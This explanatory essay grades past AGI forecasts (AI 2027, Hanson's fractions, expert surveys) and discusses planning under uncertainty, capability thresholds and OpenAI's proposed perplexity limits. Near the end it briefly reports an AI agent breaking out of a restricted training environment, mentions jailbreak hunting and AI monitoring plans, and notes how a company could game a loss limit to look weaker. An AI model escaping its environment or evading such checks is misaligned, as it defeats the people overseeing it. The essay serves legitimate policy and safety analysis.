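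A few people expected faster progress. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted something like what happened, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". One forecast that jessicata graded gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. It counts as false, but it missed by only about nine months, whereas the survey's median missed by about 28 years. A yes-or-no grade at the deadline doesn't show that difference, which matters a lot to anyone using the forecasts to plan.

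Cotra's forecast in January 2026 was more modest and came true. In Planned Obsolescence, she listed five things she thought AI would be able to do by the end of the year, giving each a probability of about 80%. One was solving the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. No model had solved the hardest problem the year before. Several AI systems got full marks in July, according to *hurtling through 2026*.

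### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions to be checked against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, took each numerical prediction about 2025 and estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The leading company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025 instead of June. AI sped up research less than the scenario had assumed, mainly because its authors later lowered their estimate of the initial speedup.

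Grading also involved some judgement. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind *AI 2027*, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error. The overall figure would have been 75% if Lifland and Kokotajlo had averaged all the predictions directly instead of averaging within categories first, but they thought that was a worse guide.

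AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI fully automating coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence at the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would come about 32 and 51 months after publication, in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that slowdown included, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

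By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, which would put full automation of coding between about March and October 2027. But the forecasters had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two estimates aren't fully comparable. Revenue had moved well ahead of the scenario by then. Todd notes that *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. The political predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, but this had apparently not happened.

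This is a good result for such a detailed scenario, but it is weaker evidence for the part people argue about, because everything graded so far comes before AI takes over AI research in the scenario and progress explodes. In a 2025 prediction included in jessicata's collection, Matthew Barnett, one of the two disagreeing Epoch AI forecasters mentioned at the start, said he expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029. He also didn't expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then. Since someone who doubts that the economy will explode by 2029 also expected the scenario to look right so far, its accuracy to date does little to settle that disagreement.

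### Hanson's fractions

Forecasting from the capability gap has fared worse than the date forecasts above. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the previous 20 years, as a fraction of the distance to human ability. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he put the figure at 5–10% for the area he knew best, reasoning about probability. He had noticed no acceleration, and thought one could even say that progress had slowed over 30 years.

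If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in the last T years, and continues at the same speed, then

years remaining = T × (1 − f) ÷ f

Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfields had covered in the past 20 years, and most gave answers below 10%. At a constant pace, a subfield that covered 10% in 20 years would need another 180 years, and one that covered 5% would need another 380. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* concludes that a simple extrapolation puts human-level AI more than a century away.

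The estimated arrival date depends a great deal on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the fractional-progress method to the 2016 survey and got a date of 2056 from all the responses. Answers from researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield implied 2162, while answers from those who had judged machine learning as a whole implied 2052.

It is too early to say that a forecast of 2200 or 2400 has failed. But the method also implies that between 2012 and 2026 AI should have covered only another 3.5 to 7% of the distance to human-level ability. That is very hard to reconcile with AI going from failing at simple sentences to proving the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's help. One of Hanson's respondents, Melanie Mitchell, had estimated 5% progress in 20 years towards human-level analogies. In a later informal test, a language model solved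 nine out of ten of the letter puzzles used in that research.

Hanson's formula overestimates the time remaining if ability grows exponentially. Suppose a score doubles every year and has to rise from 1 to 1,024, which takes ten years. After five years it has reached 32, about 3% of the way. The formula then gives another 160 years, though only five remain. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step, the score is halfway.

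Asking about acceleration should have revealed this, but people may not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* lists this among several possible explanations for why the fractions implied much later dates than researchers gave when asked directly. Another is that researchers expected a few fast-moving subfields to produce general abilities without waiting for the rest. Language models later did something close to this, taking over tasks from many subfields that had been advancing separately. By 2016, 67% of the survey's respondents did say that progress was accelerating.

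Hanson had other reasons for expecting a long wait, which didn't depend on the formula. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that the AI boom looked much like earlier booms, and that nobody knew how much research remained. He also expected progress to come in many small steps, which would make it unlikely that the last few were just ahead.

Todd made a milder version of the same mistake. He hadn't fully appreciated that if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, even though it looks more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Early progress therefore seems tiny, and people who wait for it to look impressive have little time left when it does.

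A percentage can't keep doubling once it nears 100%, so it helps to measure progress by the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Growth in the odds at the same rate for another nine months would give a score of about 90%, close to the 94% that AI had reached by September 2026.

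But this works only with a lucky choice of starting point. In late December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. Measured from that score, the odds only about doubled in 2025, and the same method gives 55% for September 2026. The better scale removes one large error, but the forecaster still has to choose which stretch of the past to extend.

At least one forecast about gaps succeeded. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks on a list he had drawn up with Brundage, and jessicata graded the prediction correct. It had a deadline and a threshold, like a good date forecast, but it didn't require an estimate of how far away human-level AI was, which Hanson's respondents got so wrong.

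### From short-range scores to AGI dates

All these scores are for milestones that were at most a few years away or that arrived long before people expected them. There is no AGI forecast that people generally agree has come true. Some have failed, at least by their own definitions. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, meaning an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. jessicata marked the prediction false.

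One might hope to find the people who are best at short-range forecasts and trust their AGI dates. In the 2022 tournament, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-term risks to humanity. The survey of 421 people produced a similar result for dates. Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. (The second group did a little better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.)

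Epoch AI uses the example of Lifland and Erdil to show why this can happen. Erdil predicted later dates largely because he doubted that benchmark scores were a good measure of progress towards AGI, so rapid progress on benchmarks could not prove him wrong.

The recent run of underestimates may not last. Many of them occurred because forecasters were slow to believe in an acceleration that began in 2024. Now that they do believe in it, they could overshoot if progress slows. Todd may already have done so on revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, the only one of his forecasts that he thinks might prove too high. Expectations have been too high before. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would make AI better at messier work too, but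 realised during 2025 that this mostly wasn't happening.

The tournament's next batch of answers is due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts gave it 9%, although only five of them answered. If Bostrom affirms it, the experts will look much better because they gave it nine times the probability. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have assigned 99% to the correct outcome and the experts 91%, which is little reason to prefer one group's dates to the other's.

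## Planning when the date is unknown

Planners have to decide what to do this year, but forecasters' past accuracy gives them little help in choosing between an AGI date of 2028 and one of 2050. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recommends "broad timelines", which spread the probability over many years, instead of short or long ones. He advises making plans that take the whole spread into account.

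### Why Ord wants a broad spread

Well-informed people still disagree about when AGI will arrive, and anyone confident in a narrow range of dates has to believe that nearly everyone whose estimate falls outside it is mistaken. But when two equally informed people disagree, each should expect to be the wrong one about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, so no single person is well placed to judge all their arguments.

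Individual experts are very unsure too. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon, had an 80% interval more than two decades wide when Ord wrote. Ord converts that forecast into US presidential terms:

| When AI matches top experts | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the most likely presidential term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Sarma and colleagues think it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true of many preparations, but the US would have a different president in 2030 than in 2027.

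Ord's own forecast is broader still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. It is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He chose this milestone partly because AGI, which he compares to a cloud, is hard to locate from close up. Ord thinks AI has already reached the cloud's hazy edge, since people can reasonably argue about whether current systems are AGI, but the dramatic changes he wants to forecast are still ahead.

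He warns officials against using uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date they like best. If experts tell a mayor that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't carry on as normal just because it may not erupt.

### What to do with a broad forecast

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may overdo it, to the point of betting on early arrival.

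In a separate note, Forethought advises that how far to lean towards early arrival should depend on both the probability of each scenario and how much good the work would do in it. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. Work that helps only in the early case would then have to do four times as much good there as the alternative would do in the late case. This is possible, because fewer people may be working on the early case and the risk of an AI takeover may be higher, but it is a lot to require. Much of the work aimed at early arrival would still be useful if AGI came late, so it wouldn't need to do as much good in the early case.

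Long projects can also be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for people to absorb it. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world before then. If the book is worthless in that case, its expected value is

0.8 × full value + 0.2 × 0 = 80% of full value

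So a book is still a better choice than any quick project that would do less than 80% as much good. Ord used to think there wasn't enough time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

The 80% figure is slightly too high, because books keep having effects for years. Suppose the book would do equal good in each of the ten years after those first five, and the yearly chance of AGI arriving stays the same. AGI in year eight would then wipe out most of the book's value, but on average the book would keep about 65%, which is still a modest discount. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for early arrival.

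Ord's other example is Giving What We Can, which he started with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate more of their income, and which more than 10,000 people have joined. Both examples show how much a long project can achieve, but Ord chose them knowing that they had had enough time and had succeeded. Someone who starts a similar organisation now can't count on another 17 years.

A group can hedge more easily than a person. One researcher can test this year's models while another trains students who will be useful in 2035, and neither has to do both. Ord therefore directs much of his advice at funders and career advisers, who influence what many people do.

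Later arrival also calls for different plans, because the world will have changed. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, and US limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. So a plan that depends on winning over the people who run today's companies and governments is mostly useful if AGI arrives early.

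Ord also advises against giving the public a single year. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but his forecast still implied a 73% chance that 2028 would end without the AI he described. Many people heard of *AI 2027* through reports that treated the scenario as a firm prediction. If 2027 passes quietly, Ord expects some of them to dismiss everyone who had warned about AI, even though their advice would still be needed in the 2030s.

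### When a broad spread is too broad

Ord's argument from disagreement is weaker when the experts are answering different questions. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, asking about every job instead of every task moved the forecast by 69 years. When such forecasts are pooled, much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. A planner should first decide which event matters and then look at how much experts disagree about when it will happen.

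A broad spread can also hide evidence that should narrow or move it. Suppose a planner takes two views seriously. On the fast view, AI research soon automates itself and AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within five years. On the slow view, the chance is 5%. If the planner gives the fast view 20% of the weight, the overall chance is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

This matches Ord's figure for the book. If new evidence turned up that was four times as likely under the fast view as under the other, the two views would deserve equal weight, and the chance of arrival within five years would rise to 42.5%. The book would then keep less than 58% of its value instead of 80%. A planner who considered only whether experts disagree would miss this change, because they would still disagree.

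In November, eight months after Ord's essay, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, which may be such evidence. Nobody knows whether this finding is four times as likely on the fast view, and some other explanations, such as more computing power for experiments, would make it weaker evidence. But it should shift the weights somewhat. This doesn't contradict Ord, who notes approvingly that experts on every side have updated. Even after the update in the example, AGI is more likely than not to be over five years away, so the planner still needs a plan for later arrival.

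A very broad forecast is also hard to prove wrong, since few people alive today will see the end of an interval that runs to 100 years. The early part is easier to check, and Ord puts the chance at 10% within three years and about 20% within five.

### Acting on abilities instead of dates

Planners can avoid some of these problems by tying their actions to a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a set response whatever the year. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a model that can help design dangerous pathogens. Such a model is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody outside the company that built it can use it yet. The safeguards it needs are much the same in 2027 as in 2035.

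The leading AI companies' safety frameworks follow this reasoning and, in principle, require no forecasting. A company lists dangerous abilities and sets a threshold for each at which stronger protection is needed. It tests its models for those abilities, and when a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to tighten its security or restrict what the model will do.

Other policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues suggest that help for displaced workers could wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, while support for research and training should continue regardless of when AGI arrives. But better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for mass layoffs before starting will be too late to help the first people who lose their jobs.

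The review also advises against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but policy didn't change dramatically in response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their importance once AI reaches them. Sarma and colleagues would rather use thresholds as prompts to reconsider existing plans. Their examples include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

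That makes a mistaken response less likely, but it also makes it easier to do nothing. A government that has only promised to reconsider can do so and then carry on as before. Ord's cloud is also a problem for thresholds, because they are easiest to agree on from far away, but a company has to apply them when it is already inside the cloud.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's policy on AI-accelerated research shows how unclear a threshold can be. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one of the two ways to meet the policy's threshold is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company doesn't think it is close to that.

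The other is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the baseline rate. Automated research, as opposed to extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the research is heading, not about a single model.

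The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects the doubling, so a rule that was supposed to depend on ability depends partly on a forecast.

The clause is needed because benchmark scores measure finished models, and by then the research behind them is months old. Anthropic told investors in late October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. METR found faster progress from October 2025 onwards and published the finding 13 months later. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models would have made about as much progress in those 13 months as they previously would have in two years.

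People would have disputed even a threshold based purely on observation. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The estimate was so close to the threshold of 2, and its margin of error so wide, that measurement couldn't settle whether Anthropic had reached it.

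The forecast is harder for outsiders to check than the measurement. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing some material, including predictions for future models. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. If someone at the company had published a date with a probability, outsiders could at least have graded it later.

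Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research, regular tests of whether its models have the goals it intends, and reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

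Some of these preparations had calendar deadlines. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding them at least as well as all those outsiders combined, at minimum for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The target date was January 1, 2027, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company finished on October 6, five weeks before announcing that it had met the research threshold. If the work had taken until the target date, it would have finished seven weeks after the announcement. A company that sets such a date is guessing how soon it will need the safeguard, even if its policy never mentions a year.

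### OpenAI's proposed limits

In late November, OpenAI proposed a stricter use of thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits, and a company could pass one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

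The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the pretraining loss that OpenAI had published a week earlier:

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematics problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

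In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques used to build AI mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, a single number, perplexity, could track that intelligence whatever product a company builds on it. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly right for setting limits but prefers it to computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. With such efficiency gains, a company could train a more capable model while staying within a limit on computing power.

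Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, including the effects of reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on loss would have treated them as equals. But GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and o1 scores 142.5. On the Epoch index, which is similar, a 15-point rise has gone with a tenfold increase in the leading company's revenue.

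Companies that had to stop improving pretraining would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The limit could then push AI development in a worse direction while the official measure stayed flat.

A company gaming a limit, unlike one gaming a benchmark, wants its model to look weaker. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's objection that the companies' loss scales aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own private code. A company about to cross the limit could choose test code that is harder to predict, which would raise its loss without any change to the model. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would make this harder. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't name anyone to check compliance, a penalty for breaking the rules or a value for the first limit.

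Perplexity has another weakness as a measure of how far AI exceeds people. A loss of 0.76 doesn't show how a model compares with a human mathematician or programmer. Somebody has to work out which abilities correspond to which loss, and the answer will change whenever companies get better performance from the same pretrained model.

The one big advantage of loss is that a company can measure it throughout pretraining and forecast it before training starts, so the company could see a limit coming and stop in time. Most tests of dangerous abilities, by contrast, need a model that is already capable enough to take them.

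### How much warning a threshold gives

A threshold that tells people to start preparing is useful only if they can finish before AI reaches the level they are preparing for. They also need time to notice that AI has crossed the threshold. So there is enough warning if

time to notice + time to respond < remaining gap ÷ pace

The remaining gap here is the distance from the threshold to the dangerous level. Suppose progress at the old pace would cover that distance in 18 months. The company needs 4 months to be sure it has crossed the threshold and 8 months to build the safeguards, about as long as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks took.

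| Pace of progress | Months until the dangerous level | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 18 | 6 |
| 1.5 times | 12 | 0 |
| 2 times | 9 | 3 too few |
| 3 times | 6 | 6 too few |

A threshold that was safe when a company chose it can become useless if AI progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, the company has to set the threshold earlier, respond faster or have the safeguards ready in advance. To choose a threshold, it therefore needs to know how much progress is likely to speed up, which is also the hardest part of forecasting a date.

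OpenAI's loss figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose companies had set a warning level at 0.76 and a danger level at 0.70. OpenAI would have taken nearly three years to get from one to the other at its average pace before February 2026, but would take less than five months at its pace since then.

The calculation is different if companies stop at the threshold, as OpenAI proposes. A company that doesn't train a more capable model until its safeguards are ready can spend three years on them, and the pace of progress no longer matters. This is a strong argument for limits over warnings. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point".

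A company that stops development loses ground to rivals that don't. According to Constantin, OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a restricted training environment, and the company says the pause set it back against its competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded companies near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms. If even one capable company stays out of such an agreement, it will keep moving toward AGI at its own pace, and the companies that stopped will need to forecast when it will reach AGI.
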